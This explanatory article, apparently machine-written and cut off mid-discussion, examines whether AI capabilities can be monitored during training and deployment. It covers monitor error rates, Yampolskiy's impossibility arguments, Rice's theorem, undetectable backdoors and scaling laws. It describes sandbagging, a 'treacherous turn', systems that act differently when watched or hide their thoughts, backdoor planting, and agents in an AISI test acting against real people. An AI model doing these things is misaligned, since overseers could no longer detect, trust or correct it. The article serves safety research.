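# Can Advanced AI Capabilities Be Continuously Monitored During Training and Deployment?

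## What monitoring an AI system means

Monitoring an AI system means examining evidence about it to report what it is doing or can do. The monitor may be a person, an ordinary computer program or a second AI model. The evidence ranges from the statistics of a training run to the commands that a finished system sends to a computer. Developers and governments want this evidence because they hope to notice a harmful action in time to stop it, or a dangerous ability in time to hold back the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models and gives the same aim, that responders should be able to step in before an incident escalates.

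How quickly monitoring must catch a problem to be "in time" varies a great deal. An AI agent, meaning a system that works through a task by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can delete a database in a second. A model in training may take weeks to acquire a skill. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, the potential harm when an agent errs or exceeds its instructions grows with how much it can access and how sensitive the setting is. Whether anyone can monitor a system continuously, from the start of training to the end of use, depends on what there is to observe along the way, which depends on how developers build the system.

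### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A training program, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly in response to examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a system already in use.

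Most of the computing goes into pretraining, in which the developer trains the network on a huge quantity of text, and often on images and sound. For text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete model that engineers can load and test while the main run continues.

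Post-training makes the base model useful. The developer may train it further on chosen examples, and usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to good results. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Reasoning models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

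The model then becomes part of a system. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Extra software around a model, called scaffolding, can let it plan ahead and act on the outside world. The distinction matters for monitoring because the same weights may accomplish far more with good tools than without them.

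A developer's own staff often use a model before the public sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it can include using the model for research on the next generation of AI. If the developer then releases the model, it can keep the weights closed, so that customers send requests to the developer's computers, or make them open, so that anyone can download the model and run it privately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out precautions for each stage: sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. Monitoring that starts only at release would miss risks that arise before then. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

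### Behaviour, propensity and capability

Monitoring an AI system can mean checking what it is doing now (its behaviour), what it tends to do (its propensity), or what it could do (its capability).

Suppose an office worker speaks only English at her desk. A colleague who sits beside her for a year and hears every word has a perfect record of her behaviour there, but he doesn't know whether she speaks Portuguese, because nobody has addressed her in it. He would learn that she does if she answered a caller from Lisbon fluently, but without such a call, a year of listening doesn't tell him either way. A test would be a better way to find out, although a poor mark would leave some doubt, because she might have had a bad day or might not want the translation work. A good mark would not tell her employer whether she tends to switch to Portuguese when a Portuguese customer rings, which is a question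 about her propensity.

The same gaps exist with AI. A capability is what a system can do under some input and setup, whether or not it ever does it. A model whose complete conversation log is harmless may therefore still have a dangerous ability that no user has happened to call on. Testers try to close this gap by elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring the ability out. They must also account for models that, like the reluctant translator, underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

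*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what the subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate the difference with an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours people of a certain age or gender. Its allocations are poor, and someone who looked only at the results might conclude that the system lacked the skill. They also stress that serious risk usually requires both enough capability and the wrong propensity.

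Their paper gives the difference a mathematical form. The standard way to model ability in psychological testing, item response theory, makes the chance of success on a task

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always helps. A propensity does not work like that, since a system can have too much of it or too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it reaches 1 midway between them. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the second curve drops out and the formula for ability returns.

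One test question offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system picks the last and an over-cautious one picks the first, and both mistakes reflect the system's attitude to risk rather than its arithmetic. A monitor therefore has to test capability and propensity differently. To measure a capability, a tester looks for the most that a system can achieve. To measure a propensity, the tester has to put the system in many situations, see what it tends to do, and hope that those situations resemble the ones it will meet in use.

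### The evidence, and who can see it

The earliest evidence is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. For text, it is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. The loss is computed at every training step, but it averages over all kinds of text and does not separately measure ability in chemistry or computer intrusion. Tests of specific abilities provide that detail, but only for the checkpoints the developer chooses to test.

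More can be monitored once a model is running. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four "oversight surfaces". Actions are what the system does to the outside world, such as running a command or sending an email. The chain of thought is the text it writes as it works out what to do. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. Messages between agents matter where several systems work together. An AI model used as a monitor usually reads text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

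Access to all this is very uneven.

| Evidence | When it exists | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Throughout training | The developer; outsiders see what the developer publishes |
| Test scores | At chosen checkpoints, and before and after release | The developer and the testers it invites; after release, anyone with access can run tests |
| Actions and messages between agents | Whenever a system works with tools or with other agents | Whoever operates the system, and the company that hosts it if it keeps records |
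| Chain of thought | Whenever a reasoning model runs | The developer; users only if the developer shows the full text |
| Activations | Whenever the model runs | Whoever runs the weights |

Releasing a model's weights changes who can observe it. Any researcher can then study the activations and the full chain of thought, but the developer cannot see what people do with their private copies. With a closed model, the developer sees nearly everything and outsiders need its permission for access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure environment on its premises. For a model in internal deployment, such arrangements are about the only way for outsiders to see primary evidence.

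### Continuous or periodic, detection or prediction

In *On monitorability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes slow monitoring from live monitoring. Slow monitoring is a periodic evaluation over an extended time, while live monitoring tracks a system as it operates so that someone can deal with a problem immediately. He applies the idea to training, testing and deployment. Which type is practical depends largely on the kind of evidence needed. A computer can log the loss at every training step and pass every action to a monitor, but a thorough capability test may take days of expert work, so it is done at intervals, and the model can change between tests.

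Periodic testing and continuous monitoring are often used together. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced real-time monitoring of evaluations after agents in one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests acted against real people. Continuous monitoring can still have low coverage, meaning that it examines only a small share of a system's activity. For example, a monitor could run day and night but examine only one conversation in a hundred.

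Detection means establishing that something has happened or is present, for example that this week's checkpoint can write a working cyberattack. Prediction would mean saying in March that the model will have that ability by May. Prediction gives the developer time to prepare, but detection may still come early enough if the developer tests a checkpoint before anyone uses it. This is easier during pretraining, when the network only predicts data and a new ability can be present in a checkpoint for days without consequence. During reinforcement learning on agent tasks, the model has tools and may use a new ability before anyone has tested for it.

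### How to count a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can miss something bad or raise an alarm over something innocent, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Most monitors produce a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more innocent ones, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate.

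The false positive rate matters more than it seems to when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent performs a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so reviewers must check about 111 false alarms for each real one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a combined score, g-mean², which is the true positive rate multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The monitor in this example would score 0.89, which looks excellent even though more than 99% of its alarms are false.

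The true positive rate is also difficult to calculate because it depends on the total number of bad cases, including those the monitor missed, and nobody knows that number in ordinary use. Developers therefore test monitors on cases where they already know the correct answer. OpenAI, for example, uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The resulting rate holds for those cases, and applies to real misconduct only to the extent that it resembles them.

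### Two senses of "monitorability"

Researchers use "monitorability" to mean two different things. Yampolskiy means the capacity to "observe, understand, and predict" a system's behaviour and outputs, so that an observer can identify advanced capabilities and unsafe impacts, and intervene, before they occur. He defines this formally and argues that advanced AI cannot be highly monitorable.

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can "predict properties of interest" in the way an agent behaves. Yampolskiy also uses the verb "predict", but here it has its statistical meaning. The monitor gets evidence about something the agent has done, such as a chain of thought, and infers a fact about it, such as whether the agent cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability in this sense depends on both the monitor and the agent, and it rises when the monitor gets better or the agent leaves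 clearer evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models, likewise uses the word for what makes a system easier or harder to monitor in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). AISI uses it to mean how far an observer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it works as its developers intended. Taylor and colleagues, also at AISI, define it more narrowly as how reliably a monitor can catch an agent that misbehaves.

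A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Suppose a model's skill at breaking into computers surprised even its developer, but every attempt is plain from its written reasoning and commands. It fails Yampolskiy's test because nobody foresaw the skill, and passes AISI's because a monitor can see the model using it. The results would be reversed for a model whose skills appeared when forecast but whose reasoning no monitor can follow. So even if nobody can foresee new capabilities, a monitor may still be able to detect what a system is doing, and a monitor's good record of catching agents is no assurance about what the next training run will produce. OpenAI, METR and AISI all use the word for what a monitor can establish from the evidence available to it. That is the usual meaning in current technical work, so any use of Yampolskiy's sense needs to be identified as his.

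## Theoretical arguments that monitoring must fail

Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is unmonitorable, by which he means that nobody can reliably predict its capabilities before they appear. *On monitorability of AI* gives well over a dozen arguments for this. Some rest on mathematical proofs, and others on the complexity of neural networks, the slowness of humans, or the possibility that a system will behave differently when watched. The arguments vary greatly in strength, and several would still allow a monitor to notice what a system has already done.

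### What the definition demands

The formal definition first appeared in a preprint, *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Take an AI system A, a set I of input states and a set O of output states, and let U be the part of O that counts as advanced capabilities. (The definition also lists a set of safety criteria, C, which plays no part in the formula.) Monitorability in Yampolskiy's sense is the ability to predict accurately, for any input state, which members of U will appear:

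M(A): I → P(U)

P(U), the power set of U, is the set of all subsets of U. If U contained only hacking and forgery, P(U) would have four members: neither, hacking alone, forgery alone, and both. For each input, the monitor must output the correct subset.

Yampolskiy treats the number of subsets of n capabilities, 2^n, as a sign of how hard the task is. That part of the argument is weak, because a forecaster who predicts rain or no rain for 20 towns also chooses among 2^20 combinations, about a million, but makes only 20 ordinary forecasts.

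The phrase "for all input states" is much more demanding. Yampolskiy calls monitorability high only if the monitor can predict accurately and confidently on every input, and he argues that high monitorability is impossible. A monitor that was right on all but one of a billion inputs would not meet this standard. He calls monitorability low when behaviour is difficult to predict, understand or control, but he does not name the wide range in between, where any real monitor would fall. Because U consists of outputs, the formula describes only behaviour on a given input, so a monitor would have to combine its predictions over every input to learn what the system can do at all.

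The claim also varies in strength. In one place, accurate prediction of unsafe impacts is "likely to be impossible", but in another, the development of specific capabilities "may be possible to predict".

### Slow people and fast machines

Many of the arguments are about human limits. People react orders of magnitude more slowly than computers, so a supervisor may still be reading an agent's first command when the agent is running its thousandth. People may not understand the plans of a system smarter than they are. There are also too few people to watch the trillions of agents that Yampolskiy imagines could exist. As training gets faster, thorough testing may take longer than the training itself.

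AI monitors remove much of this difficulty because they can read as fast as an agent writes, and an operator can run as many copies as the budget allows. But Yampolskiy states that his conclusion holds for any monitor, human or not. He argues that a narrow AI monitor may lack the breadth to judge a general system, while a highly intelligent one is itself an advanced AI that needs monitoring. He also holds that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones, but not the other way round.

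He gives no proof of this asymmetry, and it is doubtful as a general rule. An auditor can catch a trader who is far better at trading, because the auditor sees the accounts. An AI monitor can likewise have evidence and time that the agent lacks. Yampolskiy himself passes on the researcher Alexey Turchin's suggestion to run several copies of an AI on the same task from slightly different starting points and treat radically different conclusions as a warning. This method doesn't require any copy to be cleverer than the others. Experiments are needed to find how large a gap in ability a monitor can cope with, as the theoretical arguments don't supply a figure.

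### Complexity and surprise

Yampolskiy takes the idea of computational irreducibility from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Some systems are irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. A planet's orbit is different, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a century without working through every day in between. If advanced AI is irreducible, nobody can predict its behaviour faster than it unfolds.

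He doesn't show that advanced AI is irreducible, and even if it were, the consequences for monitoring would be limited. A developer testing a checkpoint runs the system step by step, so irreducibility would rule out prediction but not detection before release. Irreducibility also concerns exact behaviour, and a monitor often needs much less, just as a gauge can measure the pressure in a tyre without tracking every molecule of air.

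Yampolskiy writes that "by definition, emergent properties cannot be pre-detected", because they arise from complex interactions that the design does not explicitly encode. If "emergent" means unpredictable, the claim is true by definition, but it leaves open which capabilities, if any, are emergent. If the word means that no programmer wrote the ability into the design, the conclusion doesn't follow. Programmers don't write grammar into language models, yet it is predictable that a new model will learn it. Only measurements of training runs can establish whether a particular ability appears without warning.

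Yampolskiy makes a better argument in reply to an objection. Some researchers hold that supposedly emergent abilities already exist in a weak form in smaller models, where a tester could have found them. Yampolskiy answers that testers would still miss capabilities that nobody tests for. He quotes Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who warned in 2022 that a model's makers may not know about a skill until someone happens to enter an input that calls for it. This difficulty is real, and it affects detection as much as prediction.

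Yampolskiy also compares monitoring with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and writes that one must stop a system from learning to assess its state. The comparison fails for software because an engineer can copy a checkpoint, unlike an unknown quantum state, and test the copy while the original continues to train. A system that keeps learning after release is harder to monitor, because every tested copy goes out of date. Yampolskiy is right that tests during training cannot cover skills the system picks up later.

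Two philosophical arguments matter less. Yampolskiy notes that nobody can observe another being's conscious experience, but a monitor can look for cyberattacks without doing so. He also cites Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis, which holds that a notebook or a database can be part of a mind. An AI system that does some of its work through outside tools has no clear boundary, which is a good reason to log its traffic with those tools.

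### Systems that react to being watched

An advanced AI system might notice that someone is monitoring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns against its operators once it is powerful enough. Yampolskiy adds a more general observer effect, in which a system that recognises monitoring may behave differently because of it. He quotes Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who compare this to Volkswagen's engines, which reduced their emissions only during tests.

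These arguments describe how monitoring could fail, without giving a probability. To defeat a monitor this way, a system must recognise when concealment matters and conceal well. Researchers can test for both abilities, and they have already seen models recognise tests. The Volkswagen case also suggests monitoring AI systems in real use as a countermeasure. Engineers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software had no sign of a test.

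Monitoring a system's actions doesn't help against one that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because until then its record would be as clean as a loyal system's. Yampolskiy reports a partial answer from Turchin, who argues that a system cannot start hiding its thoughts before it decides to, so that decision may be visible. If developers log everything from the beginning and can reproduce earlier states, they can later use better tools to look for that decision.

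### Rice's theorem and the contrary robot

The formal arguments begin with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". The decider would be wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

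Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is "never prints the password". For any program Q, we can build a second program that runs Q with its output hidden and prints the password if Q ever stops. The second program is safe exactly when Q runs forever, so a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved is impossible.

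Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of impossibility results and class Rice's theorem as proved. Yampolskiy has suggested that unmonitorability could also follow from AI being unexplainable and unpredictable, but the survey classes his argument for unexplainability as unproved. It classes the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved without full rigour, with a question about what "superhuman" means.

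Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) point out in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* that robots and AI agents don't quite fit Rice's theorem. The theorem is about programs that take an input and compute, perhaps forever, whereas a robot senses, plans and acts in repeated rounds and has to produce some action in finite time in each one. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore prove new results about whether an observer who knows a robot's program can always tell if the robot will obey a set of rules.

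For robots with unlimited memory, the argument relies on Turing's halting problem. It uses a robot that, in each round, obeys the rules and also runs 100 more steps of some unrelated program. If that program ever stops, the robot switches to a mode in which it sometimes breaks the rules. An observer who could tell whether the robot always obeys could therefore tell whether the program ever stops.

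Real robots have limited memory, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give another proof, which concerns the advice that one robot sends to another. Suppose the receiver must turn left or right, and the observer considers "go left" ethical advice and "go right" unethical. The observer has a device that examines both robots' programs and the receiver's situation and predicts whether the advice will be ethical. Now suppose the adviser is programmed to use the same device. It checks whether a robot with the receiver's program would give ethical advice in this situation, then advises "right" if the device predicts yes and "left" if it predicts no. If the receiver runs the same program as the adviser, the device is predicting the adviser's own advice, and either prediction will be wrong.

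The proof works even if the device is not an algorithm, because it uses only the device's answers. But it assumes that the device is deterministic, that it never answers "I don't know", and that the robot has access to it. A developer can keep the monitor on a separate machine with more computing power than the agent, and can let it refer doubtful cases to a person. The proof also assumes that the device works out the advice from the programs and the situation. The paradox doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the finished message before delivery, since the adviser has already made its choice. And the theorem shows only that every such device fails for some robot in some situation, possibly a robot that nobody would have a reason to build.

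### How far the proofs reach

Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so any question about its responses is decidable, in principle, by trying them all.

In practice, nobody could test a model on every possible input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them, and frontier models accept inputs far longer than that.

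A proof can cover every case without checking each one, however. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without testing every pair. Similarly, a proof that exploited a network's structure could cover an astronomical number of inputs at once. Rice's theorem doesn't exclude such a proof, because it only rules out a single method that works for every program. Engineers have proved that certain programs, including an operating-system kernel, meet their specifications. But they wrote those programs with proof in mind, whereas a frontier model's weights come from training, so a proof about the model is much harder to find.

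The property to prove should also be stated in terms of how likely a model is to produce a given text, because nearly every model can, strictly speaking, produce nearly any text. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they have computed, and almost every token has at least a tiny probability.

An agent with external memory may escape the finite bound. If it can write notes to files and read them back, the network works like the fixed control unit of a machine whose memory grows as needed. If the network also followed instructions reliably, the machine could run any program, and the results of Turing and Rice would apply. An actual disk is finite, but a single terabyte has 2^(8 trillion) possible states, far too many to check. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann similarly grant that unlimited memory is too strong an assumption for real robots, but think the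 theorem shows what kind of limits an observer may face.

The problem is far easier with a time limit. Rice's theorem is about what a program will ever do, on any input, but whether a particular agent deletes a particular database within the next hour can be determined by running it for an hour.

### Undetectable backdoors

Yampolskiy also relies on a result from cryptography about models that somebody has deliberately tampered with. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate in every test the bank runs, but it contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the company use a secret key to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

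Formally, an honest procedure, Train, produces a classifier h, while a dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier h̃ and a key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h.

How hard a backdoor is to detect depends greatly on what the examiner can see. In the black-box version, the examiner can only send inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can add this type of backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Someone who could inspect the model's inner workings might still notice the added mechanism.

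In the white-box version, the examiner can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The proofs cover only simple models in which part of the network consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one family of models, detecting this would require an efficient solution to a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For a basic network with one hidden layer, the guarantee that the tampering is undetectable depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. The difficulty of both problems is assumed rather than proven, though the assumptions are well studied, and an efficient algorithm for either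 problem would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

A backdoor like this requires someone who holds a key and intends to hide it, and ordinary training involves no such person. Training strengthens an ability because the ability helps with the training tasks, so inputs that resemble those tasks tend to elicit it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to take this difference seriously. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, and cannot change the weights or the random numbers. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger the bad behaviour. If training can install that rule, training is a method for learning the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same method. If the rule is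 too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic one would be, training cannot install it.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when Kaneko used a secret that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

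The result is about reconstructing a rule from known triggers. It doesn't help an examiner who has no triggers to start from, or who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists. Still, it suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident, since training would have to learn something hard to learn. This reasoning would not apply if a capable model's own planning led it to act only on a signal that testers could not produce, because there would then be a party with a secret.

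Goldwasser and colleagues also look at defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The client could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer used them, but this takes considerably more work than honest training and is much harder to arrange when the trainer also provides the expertise. Adding noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the client knows roughly how much the trigger alters the input. Backdoors based on signatures can survive a little further training. Monitoring the system in use offers another chance to catch a backdoor that no examiner can find in advance, because the backdoor still has to change the model's behaviour when someone triggers it, and the resulting action may be plain to see.

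### What a finite record can settle

Any log of a system's activity is finite. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs as they run, has a precise account of what a finite log can establish. The field uses "monitorable" in yet another sense, to describe a property of a program's runs rather than an AI system. Pnueli and Zaks call a property monitorable after a given log if some continuation of that log would settle for good whether the property holds.

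In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues compare this definition with its rivals. A finite record positively determines a property if every possible continuation satisfies it, and negatively determines it if none does. Applied to an AI agent, this gives four cases:

| Property | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends customer data outside the company | No, the next action might do so | Yes, with one forbidden message |
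| The agent eventually files its report | Yes, once it has filed | No, it might still file |
| The agent asks for help only a finite number of times | No | No |
| The agent sends no customer data outside before midnight | Yes, at midnight | Yes, with one forbidden message |

Most of what people want from a safe system has the form of the top row. An alarm can show that the system has violated such a requirement, but the absence of an alarm shows only that it hasn't done so yet.

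Aceto and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. If runs may end at any point, a monitor that reaches a verdict on every run and is never wrong can exist only for trivial properties, which hold of all runs or of none. This is because the monitor must judge even the empty run, in which nothing has happened, and its verdicts are final, so its first verdict also applies to every longer run. Researchers in this field usually require only that a monitor never give a wrong verdict, and allow it to stay undecided. Far more properties can be monitored under this weaker requirement.

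### One success and many failures

A statement about what a system can do is harder to test than a statement about what it does. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb study such statements formally in *If At First You Don’t Succeed*. They write ⟨a⟩tt for "the system can perform action a" and [a]ff for "the system cannot perform action a". A single run in which the system performs a proves the first statement, but a run without a does not prove the second, because the system may have been able to perform a and done something else.

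Observing several runs of a system can refute rules that a single run cannot. One such rule is that a server which can accept a query cannot also close the connection at that point. A single run begins with only one of these actions, so refuting the rule takes two runs from the same starting state, one beginning with a query and the other with a closure. This gets harder later in a run, because two runs that look alike so far may have reached different internal states. Achilleos and colleagues deal with this by using knowledge of which actions are deterministic. AI developers are well placed to compare runs because they can restore a saved copy of a system and rerun it from an identical state. Even so, no number of runs can show what a system cannot do, because each run can only add to the list of things it can do.

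The same holds for AI capabilities. A model has a capability if it succeeds under at least one combination of input and setup, so a single success is enough to show it. A model lacks the capability only if it fails under every combination, including all possible prompts, tools and extra training, and testers can try only a few of these.

A model's success on a task is good evidence of a capability only if luck or memory would not explain it, as with a working attack on newly written software. Picking the right answer out of four is very weak evidence, and so is repeating a solution from the training data.

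Failures are also evidence, though not proof. If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that it fails all of n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 straight failures a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%. That may not be low enough, because a rate just under 0.1% would still produce nearly 1,000 successes in a million attempts. The bound also applies only to the prompts and tools that the tester used, and a better prompt may raise the success rate considerably.

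The more likely a test is to elicit a capability that a model has, the more reassuring it is when the model fails. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a model can do something dangerous, and a test would reveal the ability 90% of the time if the model had it. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 9%. If the test would reveal the ability only half the time, the probability drops only to 33%. Failing a second test that is also 90% reliable would lower the 9% to 1%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They may not be, since a model that deliberately underperformed on one test would probably do the same on the other. People who disagree about the value of negative results therefore disagree largely about how well tests elicit capabilities.

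Propensities are different, because a single example can't prove or disprove them. One lie or one honest answer, for instance, doesn't establish whether a model tends to lie.

Someone who understood how a system works could show that it lacks a capability. Engineers don't need to test whether a pocket calculator can speak French, for example, because they know how it is built. Doing the same for a neural network would require a far better understanding of its weights than testing alone can give.

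### What an imperfect monitor is worth

Brcic and Yampolskiy reasonably conclude that results like Rice's theorem rule out "100%-guarantees for security", but a developer can't use those results to work out whether a given monitor will catch 99% of harmful actions or 9%. Yampolskiy himself calls continuous monitoring after deployment "crucial" and recommends logs, adversarial testing and AI systems that check one another, though he expects them to reduce the risks only partially.

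The value of an imperfect monitor depends a lot on what people do when it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent repeatedly attempts something harmful, and the monitor catches and blocks each attempt with a probability of 90%. If the operator lets the agent keep running, about 10 of every 100 attempts succeed. If the operator shuts the agent down at the first alarm, an average of (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or about 0.11, attempts succeed. This assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of detection. An agent that had learned what the monitor misses would succeed much more often.

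Some harms leave no time for a response. The first attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding whatever the operator does afterwards, which might be acceptable if the agent is deleting test files but not if it is helping someone release a dangerous virus. Yampolskiy's gravest concern is a training run that produces a system able to improve itself faster than anyone can react. He infers that nobody can guarantee the safety of any large training run. The lack of a guarantee does not imply that monitoring is impossible. The remaining disagreement is about how likely such a run is and how much warning the earlier checkpoints would give.

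## Predicting capabilities from training measurements

A developer can record several measurements at every step of a training run. The most important one in pretraining is the loss, but engineers also log measurements that can reveal technical problems, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. They periodically compute the loss on text kept out of the training data, and they can do this separately for Python code, medical papers or Swedish novels. In reinforcement learning, they log the average reward, the share of practice tasks the model completes and the length of its answers. All these measurements are automatic and take little compute, so they are the closest a developer can get to continuous monitoring during training.

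However, a developer who wants to use the loss to foresee a particular ability, such as finding a flaw in a web server, has to predict how far the loss will fall and then what a model with that loss will be able to do. Developers are good at the first prediction and much worse at the second.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as the model, the dataset and the computing grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the results with

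L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: no amount of skill tells a reader which name a novelist is about to give a character. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data.

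Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss only to about 1.81. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-fitted the formula to the data and got somewhat different constants.

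To forecast a large run, a developer trains a series of small models with the same method, fits the constants and extrapolates. This works mainly because loss is an average over very many predictions, so irregular progress on particular kinds of text evens out. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a more specific explanation. It proposes that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those that help most often. If the skills' frequencies of use follow a power law, total loss falls smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly. This hypothesis would explain why loss is predictable while abilities are surprising, but its best support comes from artificial tasks.

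The same averaging hides individual skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the model's probability for the right token from 10% to 90%. The average loss then falls by ln(9)/1,000,000, or about 0.000002. That change would be too small to see on a graph, even though the skill might be the one a safety team is worried about.

OpenAI reported using the method for GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also forecast the model's programming ability by extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate on most of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing. OpenAI registered these HumanEval forecasts before training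 finished, and they were mostly close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

The report also described failures of prediction. One test, hindsight neglect, measures whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible when its outcome suggests otherwise. Earlier models did worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have predicted the wrong direction.

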